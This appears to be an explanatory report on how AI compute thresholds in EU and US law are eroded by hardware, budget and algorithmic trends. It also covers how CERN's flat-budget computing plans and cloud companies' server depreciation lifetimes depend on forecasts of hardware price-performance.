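training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a short piece of text) needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, and slightly more than 10^25 to train on 17 trillion.

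The Act, published in July 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that used less.

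A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must use the model's capabilities to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can correct individual mistakes, whether a model was wrongly classified or wrongly left out. But if the threshold is badly out of date, the Commission has many more of these cases to handle.

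Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also calls for adjusting the threshold over time. The Commission can do this by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 sets no dates for review, so it is hard to say when an amendment is overdue.

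Governments and experts were already asking for a change to the threshold in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026).

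The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the amending law postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes these amendments, still has the threshold of 10^25 that legislators chose in 2023, so that threshold was in place when enforcement began six days later. The Commission then gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

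### How hardware, budgets and algorithms erode the limit

As hardware gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets can exceed a fixed FLOP limit. Epoch AI's older estimate for individual AI chips was that a dollar buys roughly 30 percent more computation each year. At 30 percent, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost less than half as much after three years. A developer that can afford only 10^24 FLOP today could pass a 10^25 limit in nine years without spending more.

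Budgets have grown much faster than hardware has improved. Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the same developer would pass the limit in less than three years if hardware prices stayed the same, and in two years if hardware also kept improving at its past rate.

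Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because a developer can reach the same capability with less computation and stay below the limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would need only 4.4 × 10^23 three years later. Across the interval, the three-year reduction ranges from sixfold to 150-fold.

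The correct adjustment therefore depends on what the threshold is for. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and uses the central rates.

| Purpose of the threshold | What it should follow | Correct value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover runs above a fixed real cost | Hardware prices | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Cover runs close to the largest | Hardware prices and budgets | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Cover models above a fixed capability | Algorithms | 4.4 × 10^23 |

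The last two values differ almost 700-fold. Under Article 51, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which suggests raising it as the largest training runs grow. But if the aim is to cover models capable enough to help someone cause serious harm, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The article lists both hardware and algorithms as reasons to amend the threshold but doesn't specify the direction. US export officials faced a similar choice between setting limits by what was widely available and by what was dangerous, and they mostly chose availability.

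The rate for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from one change in model design whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and that algorithms for small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that is right, small developers will take longer than the 8-month figure suggests to build dangerous models below the threshold, and the case for cutting the threshold sharply is weaker.

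### Cost and revenue tests in US states

US legislators have mostly used a higher limit of 10^26 operations. It first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Several state bills combined it with a dollar threshold.

| Law | Training computation | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
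| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced its cost test with a revenue test like California's.

The cost test in SB 1047 was an index based on measured prices. Developers would have priced their training at the average market price of cloud computing when it began, and the $100 million threshold would have risen with consumer prices. As computing became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more of it, so the effective limit would have risen without an amendment.

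Whether the $100 million cost test exempts any model above 10^26 operations can depend on the number format used in training. An H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second at its peak with 16-bit numbers. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $190 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The cost test would then exempt no model above 10^26. With 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, so the cost falls to $95 million and the test exempts a model that only just exceeds 10^26.

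An unexpected rise in rents can also lower the effective limit. Training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers would have cost about $71 million at the one-year contract price of October 2025, and about $114 million at the price a year later. Because a chip shortage had raised rents, the law would have covered a developer who started the project a year later instead of exempting them.

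Over a longer period, the cost test matters more. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the 16-bit training run that costs $190 million now will cost $12 million in ten years. A law with only the 10^26-operation limit would then cover $12 million projects. With the cost test, the law would apply only to projects that used at least about 8 × 10^26 operations.

A revenue test does not depend on hardware prices, and it exempts small firms from the strictest duties. But it measures the size of the company rather than the model, so a well-funded start-up could spend a billion dollars on training and still avoid those duties because its revenue was below $500 million.

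California's SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including the definition of a frontier model. The department cannot change the computing threshold, so an update still depends on the legislature. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new computing threshold from 2027, while keeping the $100 million test.

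### Chip allowances in the diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on the diffusion of AI that limited chip exports several years ahead. It divided countries into three groups and gave most countries in the middle group an allowance for 2025 to 2027. The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bits per number. Epoch AI's price series uses the same measure. Each country's basic allowance was 790 million, enough for about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 each. A company that met security requirements could install much more, up to a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

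An allowance in this unit accounts for faster chips, since a chip with twice the score uses up twice as much of it, but not for cheaper performance. By late 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times as much of this performance per dollar as the H100, so a country could have filled its whole allowance with GB300s for 43 percent of what H100s would have cost. The limit would therefore have restricted smaller and smaller investments as performance got cheaper. Officials may have wanted this if they cared about the total computing power abroad, but the rule would have become steadily stricter for a country with a constant budget.

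The rule also controlled the export of the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone could already download. The threshold therefore moved with what was available, much like the test officials used for computers in the 1990s.

The government dropped the allowances within four months, before they could be tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. A multi-year allowance is useful for planning only if the next government keeps it.

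### How many models each threshold would cover

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as more companies can afford large training runs. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast, with 90 percent intervals, how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
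| Over 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025–28 (medians) |

The number of new models above each fixed threshold was expected to rise every year, so multiplying a threshold by ten only delays the problem. If the largest training runs grow about threefold a year, as the rates for hardware and budgets imply, the delay is about two years.

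A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. An office that can examine 20 models a year could probably handle every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run, but it would soon fall behind with a fixed limit of 10^25 operations. The forecast is based on past growth in spending and computation. If AI investment fell sharply, the fixed thresholds could seem reasonable for much longer.

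A relative threshold can remove a model's extra duties even though the model is as capable as before. Suppose the limit is a tenth of the largest training run so far, which used 10^26 FLOP. If one company then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises from 10^25 to 10^26, and every model between the two limits loses its extra duties. The company with the largest run can exempt its own older models in this way. Developers also need to know how much computation their biggest competitor used, which companies often keep secret.

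A regulator could reduce these problems by announcing the limit once a year and ignoring any single unusually large training run when setting it. It could also keep existing models covered and apply the new limit only to later ones. Developers would still know the limit for a year at a time, which they would not under a formula that changed with each new model.

The EU already uses a relative threshold for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. This works better than a relative limit for the whole industry because it refers to one known model whose total does not change. The company still has to find out that total, and the guidelines provide fixed thresholds to use instead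 if it cannot.

### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using training computation to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate computation before training begins, which they cannot do for most capabilities, and outsiders can partly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models. Such runs are expensive, so a threshold set at that scale exempts most small developers and researchers. Heim and Koessler think computation is too crude a measure of risk to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

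The main objection to computing thresholds is that computation and risk may not stay closely linked. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that this link is uncertain and changes quickly, and that current thresholds are likely to miss some risks. Developers can improve a model with better data or train it on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also let it use more computation when it answers a question, which adds nothing to the training total.

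An early example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less computation, while many other models were probably already over the limit. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models over it, but would also let more models with frontier capabilities fall below it.

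*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects to relying on a single number. The original proposal for the AI Act regulated systems by their use, regardless of the technology they contained, and the computing threshold departed from that approach. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know all of its uses until after release, so a test based on use would come late.

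The unit may also become outdated, as MTOPS did. The laws count an operation on a 4-bit number the same as one on a 16-bit number. A developer who switches to shorter numbers can do more operations in the same time, and so get closer to the threshold without necessarily training a more capable model. Weighting operations by length would fix this distortion, but it would understate training runs that use short numbers with little loss of accuracy. A legislature can avoid another ten-year argument about the unit by letting the regulator change both the threshold and how it counts operations.

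These objections matter less if something else can bring a model under the law. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the 10^25 threshold, using criteria such as capabilities and number of users. The EU can therefore tolerate a threshold that misses some models, provided that officials test smaller ones. A threshold that is too low mostly creates extra paperwork, because developers can contest the classification. If regulators think that missing a dangerous model is much worse than examining a harmless one, they should set a low threshold and release harmless models quickly, instead of trying to find one number that sorts models correctly.

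## Planning budgets and equipment lifetimes

Budgets can depend as much as laws do on a hardware forecast, which is often just one percentage in a spreadsheet or one line in the notes to a company's accounts. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, assumes in its computing plans that machines will keep getting cheaper. The largest cloud companies assume that most of their servers will stay useful for five or six years. Fast progress would help CERN but could make the cloud companies' servers obsolete early.

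### CERN's flat budget

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together, and physicists need a great deal of computing to reconstruct each collision. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), made up of more than 140 computing centres in over 40 countries, stores and processes the data (Litmaath, 2026, *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*). An upgraded version of the collider, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in mid-2030 (Atzori, 2026).

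Planners use what the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) calls the "flat budget model". They assume that yearly spending does not rise, so capacity grows only because each year's money buys more than the last. They multiply today's capacity by an assumed growth factor for each year and compare the result with the experiments' expected needs.

The assumed rate has fallen over time, though not steadily. Bird (2014) used 20 percent a year for processors and 15 percent for disk and tape. *LHC Computing Challenges* (Meinhard 2018) used 15 percent for processors and 20 percent for disk, based on CERN's own purchases. For a review in 2020, WLCG (2020) set a rate of 10 percent for everything, but conceded that its parameters might not be the most realistic. Campana (2021) reported that 20 percent was still holding, but with large fluctuations, and that prices now depended more on markets than on technology.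 The *Physics Briefing Book* puts the best current estimate at about 10 percent, "if not less".

The rates were lower mainly because of recent purchases. *Computing Technology and Market Evolution* (Panzer-Steindel, 2024) found that processors had improved by about 20 percent a year over five years, but more slowly in the last two. Disk prices had recently risen.

Planners also seem to mean different things by "20 percent". The *Physics Briefing Book* describes a yearly fall in unit cost, but its ten-year results, roughly sixfold at 20 percent and 2.5-fold at 10 percent, match yearly growth in capacity. A 20 percent annual fall in cost would give 9.3-fold. Panzer-Steindel calculated that 10 percent instead of 20 would make a 1.8-fold difference by 2029. That fits five years of falling costs, while five years of growing capacity would give 1.5.

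### Ten years at 10 and 20 percent

Suppose a laboratory spends the same amount every year, keeps each machine for five years, and has been getting 20 percent more capacity for its money each year. If its latest purchase provides 1 unit of capacity, the previous one provides 0.83, and the five purchases in use provide 3.59 in total. Improvement then slows to 10 percent. Next year the laboratory adds 1.1 units and retires its oldest machines, which provide 0.48, so its total capacity rises to 4.21.

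The laboratory's total capacity grows by 17 percent in a year when hardware improves by only 10 percent, because the retiring machines date from a period of fast progress and have little capacity compared with their replacements. That growth takes five years to slow to 10 percent, so a planner who tracks only installed capacity will notice the slowdown late.

Retirement also takes up more of the budget when progress is slow. At a steady growth rate g and a lifetime of L years, the share of each year's spending that merely replaces retired capacity is:

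replacement share = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^L

With five-year lifetimes, this is 40 percent at 20 percent growth and 62 percent at 10 percent growth. Bird had assumed 25 percent.

The table shows the laboratory's capacity after ten years as a multiple of its starting capacity. In the last two rows, machine prices double in the first year and then improve at the stated rate from the higher level.

| Yearly improvement | Machines kept 5 years | Machines kept 8 years |
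|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 20%, after prices double | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 10%, after prices double | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Doubling prices once lowers capacity by about as much as cutting annual improvement from 20 percent to 10 percent for ten years. In the worst case, with machines kept for five years, capacity barely grows at first and is 6 percent below its starting level in year five.

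### The gap between need and supply

Early projections far exceeded any flat budget. CERN's *HL-LHC computational challenge for ATLAS and CMS experiments* estimated that the yearly computing cost of the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, could rise 10- to 20-fold, even after allowing for better hardware. Physicists have since narrowed the gap with better software. *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) cites ATLAS projections of a 2.5- to 5-fold increase in the first high-luminosity run and another doubling by the end of the next.

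Comparing these needs with the table is only approximate, because the starting years differ. At 20 percent, a flat budget would cover the whole range for the first run, but at 10 percent it would cover only the lower part. The *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025) also warned that ATLAS might need more than its budget could buy, even with aggressive software development.

Then memory prices rose sharply. In *Sustainable Computing in an Era of Rising Hardware Costs*, Atzori, Fisk and Girone describe a $6.5 million order that the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, placed in September 2025. The manufacturer cancelled the order because filling it would have lost too much money. The price was $13 million in February 2026 and $19 million three weeks later. The price of an ordinary scientific server rose from $32,000 to $95,000 in a year, while that of an eight-GPU machine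 rose only from $250,000 to $350,000. A program once had to run 10 to 20 times faster on GPUs to justify buying them, but now three to five times faster is enough.

Atzori and colleagues conclude that if computers now cost twice as much, even 20 percent yearly improvement would provide no more computing than the old 10 percent forecast, which is consistent with the table. CC-IN2P3's *Retour HEPiX printemps @Lisbonne* (2026), a French summary of a CERN talk, reports an "existential threat for WLCG flat budget", though mainly for storage, because most centres had bought processors the year before.

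CMS published a new computing model in March 2026. Bouvet and Duflot (2026), in *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR*, report that it assumes costs will fall by 5 to 15 percent a year and puts the cost of the processors needed for the first high-luminosity run at about 100 million Swiss francs. They add that even the model's minimal scenario is unaffordable. In June, according to WLCG, the reviewers of LHC computing called for continuous monitoring of hardware costs. A plan based on an assumed percentage should have included such monitoring from the beginning.

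### An accounting lifetime is a forecast

A company that buys a server records the cost as an expense spread over the server's expected useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives an example in which servers that cost $1 billion add $167 million a year to expenses over six years, or $333 million over three. The company has paid the same cash either way, but its reported profit differs.

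A server can keep running long after it stops being worth running. Suppose the rent it earns falls in step with the price of new computing, while its yearly running cost stays the same. It stops paying its way after:

useful life = ln(first-year rent ÷ yearly running cost) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If running costs start at a fifth of the rent, a six-year useful life implies that price-performance grows about 31 percent a year, and a three-year life implies 71 percent. If they start at two-fifths, the same lives imply 17 and 36 percent. So a dispute about useful lives is partly about hardware progress and partly about electricity and hosting costs.

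The four largest cloud and internet companies mostly lengthened their estimates until 2025.

| Company | Server life | Effective | Change in that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 to 5 years | January 2022 | −$3.6 billion, including network equipment |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years, in two steps | During 2022 | −$0.9 billion |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | July 2022 | about −$3.7 billion |
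| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | January 2023 | −$3.9 billion, including network equipment |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | January 2024 | −$3.2 billion |
| Amazon | 6 to 5 years, for some equipment | January 2025 | +$1.4 billion |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years, for most servers | January 2025 | −$2.9 billion |

Amazon had already raised its estimate of server life from three years to four in 2020, when, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Moore's law "was waning". Slower progress is a good reason to expect servers to last longer. In filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon attributed the 2022 change to better hardware, software and data centre design, and the 2025 reversal to faster technological development, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate on the same day that Amazon shortened its own. Meta's 2022 changes had covered only non-AI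 servers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta Will Run its Servers For Up to 5 Years*.

### The dispute over AI chips

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of writing off their equipment too slowly. He thinks AI hardware has an economic life of two to three years, and he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to *The Useful Life Question*, he expected this to inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent.

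According to National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers assume useful lives of four to six years based on how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) defends the companies on different grounds. A useful life is how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost. A life that is too long eventually leads to a loss, as when Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

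That correction can come late and all at once. Suppose a company has depreciated $1 billion of servers for three years on a six-year schedule, then decides they will last only one more year. It must charge the remaining $500 million in that year, three times the previous annual amount. Anyone who used the profits from the first three years to value the company would have been misled.

Cooper sees a bigger problem in the US accounting rules. Unlike international rules, they do not require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. If a company applies one average life to chips and longer-lived equipment together, its early depreciation charges can be too low even when the average is right.

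### How long older chips keep earning

AI chips rarely wear out within six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year, though these rates are based on only six failed cards. Cloud providers have also rented out models long after their release. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch, and Google kept its last P100s, a 2016 design, running until September 2026. But these ages count from the model's launch, so a V100 that Azure bought three years after launch would have worked for only five.

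It is harder to settle whether old chips earn enough. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out 70 percent of the time brings in about $16,800 a year. That is more than half of what the chip cost in 2023, before subtracting running costs and the cost of the rest of the server. A three-year-old H100 still has value, so Burry's estimate of two to three years looks too short for that generation.

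Measured by replacement cost, H100s have lost value faster than a six-year depreciation schedule assumes. By late 2025 a buyer could get an H100's peak performance from the newer GB300 for 43 percent of the H100's price. Under a six-year schedule, an H100 bought at the end of 2023 would still have been on the books at 67 percent of its cost. The chip shortage has kept rents high. If supply catches up, H100 rents should fall towards the level implied by replacement cost, and the chips could become unprofitable well before their sixth year.

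Rajgopal (2026) similarly points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. Chips from before 2020 may be better evidence than the H100. Their median posted rent in Sarı's index fell about 40 percent between October 2024 and November 2026, despite the shortage. That is a fall of 22 percent a year, equivalent to price-performance growing about 28 percent a year. With running costs at a fifth of the first-year rent, the formula gives a useful life of about six and a half years.

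Equal yearly depreciation charges are doubtful even if six years is the right lifetime. With 30 percent growth and the same running costs, a server earns 79 percent of its six-year surplus in the first three years, but straight-line depreciation charges only half of its cost over that time. A company could keep the six-year life and charge more in the early years, which would answer much of the critics' objection.

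Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta recorded $41.6 billion of depreciation in the first quarter of 2026, up 36.9 percent from a year earlier, according to CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch*. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes to short-lived assets, mostly processors and GPUs (Axios' *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*, 2026).

### Why faster progress helps one plan and hurts the other

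The table applies the same rates of progress to both plans. The capacity column assumes a steady rate throughout, and the last column assumes that running costs start at a fifth of the rent.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Growth in flat-budget capacity over ten years | Years until a server's rent only covers its running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6-fold | 17 |
| 20% | 6.2-fold | 9 |
| 30% | 14-fold | 6 |
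| 49% | 54-fold | 4 |

Faster hardware progress helps CERN, which has most of its purchases ahead of it and does not rent out its machines. Its old processors do the same physics as before, and its next purchase buys more computing. A cloud company also pays less for future computing, but its competitors can buy the new machines and undercut the rent it charges for its old ones. Faster progress therefore hurts anyone who has just spent heavily and must recover the money from rents.

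The price surge of 2026 invalidated CERN's forecasts and raised the earnings of companies that already owned chips. Meta extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years. In 2024, Panzer-Steindel had proposed that CERN keep its machines for at least seven years, citing Microsoft's longer server lives as a precedent. Keeping machines longer was a way for CERN to save cash, but a longer accounting life saves a cloud company cash only if it also replaces the servers later.

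### When to wait and when to buy

Waiting a year saves money if prices fall, but the buyer loses a year of use. If the machine would retire on the same date either way, waiting is better when:

value of this year's use, after running costs < price × [1 − 1 ÷ ((1 + g) × (1 + r))]

Here r is the interest rate. Slower progress strengthens the case for buying now. At 5 percent interest, the buyer of a $10,000 machine should wait if a year's use is worth less than about $2,060 when growth is 20 percent, or less than about $1,340 when growth is 10 percent.

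A similar rule applies to one very long calculation that must stay on the machine that starts it. If it would take N years on today's machine, waiting w years and then running it takes w + N ÷ (1 + g)^w years. Waiting helps only if N is greater than 1 ÷ ln(1 + g), which is 5.5 years at 20 percent growth and 10.5 years at 10 percent. At 20 percent growth, a ten-year calculation would finish about 15 months sooner if its owner waited 3.3 years to start it, but at 10 percent the owner should start immediately.

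CERN had good reason to wait, because the collider's long shutdown reduces the value of extra computing before 2030. Panzer-Steindel advised against major purchases so that the laboratory could save around 50 million francs for the restart. If the computing each franc buys grew by 20 percent a year, money held from 2024 to 2028 would buy about twice as much. But if servers still cost three times as much in 2028, it would buy about 30 percent less than in 2024, even with that growth.

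Saving everything for one large purchase makes the capacity bought depend on the prices of just one or two years. Under the flat budget with 10 percent growth and five-year lifetimes, a one-year doubling of prices would reduce that year's total capacity by only 12 percent, because most of the machines were bought earlier. A single purchase at the doubled price would provide half the planned capacity. CERN could spread its purchases over several years, giving up some of the expected saving to reduce the risk.

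Replacing a server saves money once a new machine's full yearly cost per unit of work, including a share of its purchase price, falls below the old one's running cost per unit of work. In an example from Atzori and colleagues, a server costs 10,000 francs and uses about 2,450 francs of electricity and cooling a year. If new machines use the same power but do 15 percent more work with each passing year, and the owner spreads the purchase price over five years, replacement pays after 4.3 years at the old price, 6.9 years if the price doubles, and 8.9 years if it triples.

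That supports their proposal to keep processors for eight to ten years instead of the usual five or six, at least while prices stay near their 2026 level. But manufacturers rarely sell support contracts beyond five years, and centres would need room and power for a larger mix of old and new machines. Some centres already keep processors this long. *ALICE-USA Computing Project PEAP 2026 Overview* (Chakaberia, 2026) lists processors from 2015 still in use at two American laboratories, many of them out of warranty.
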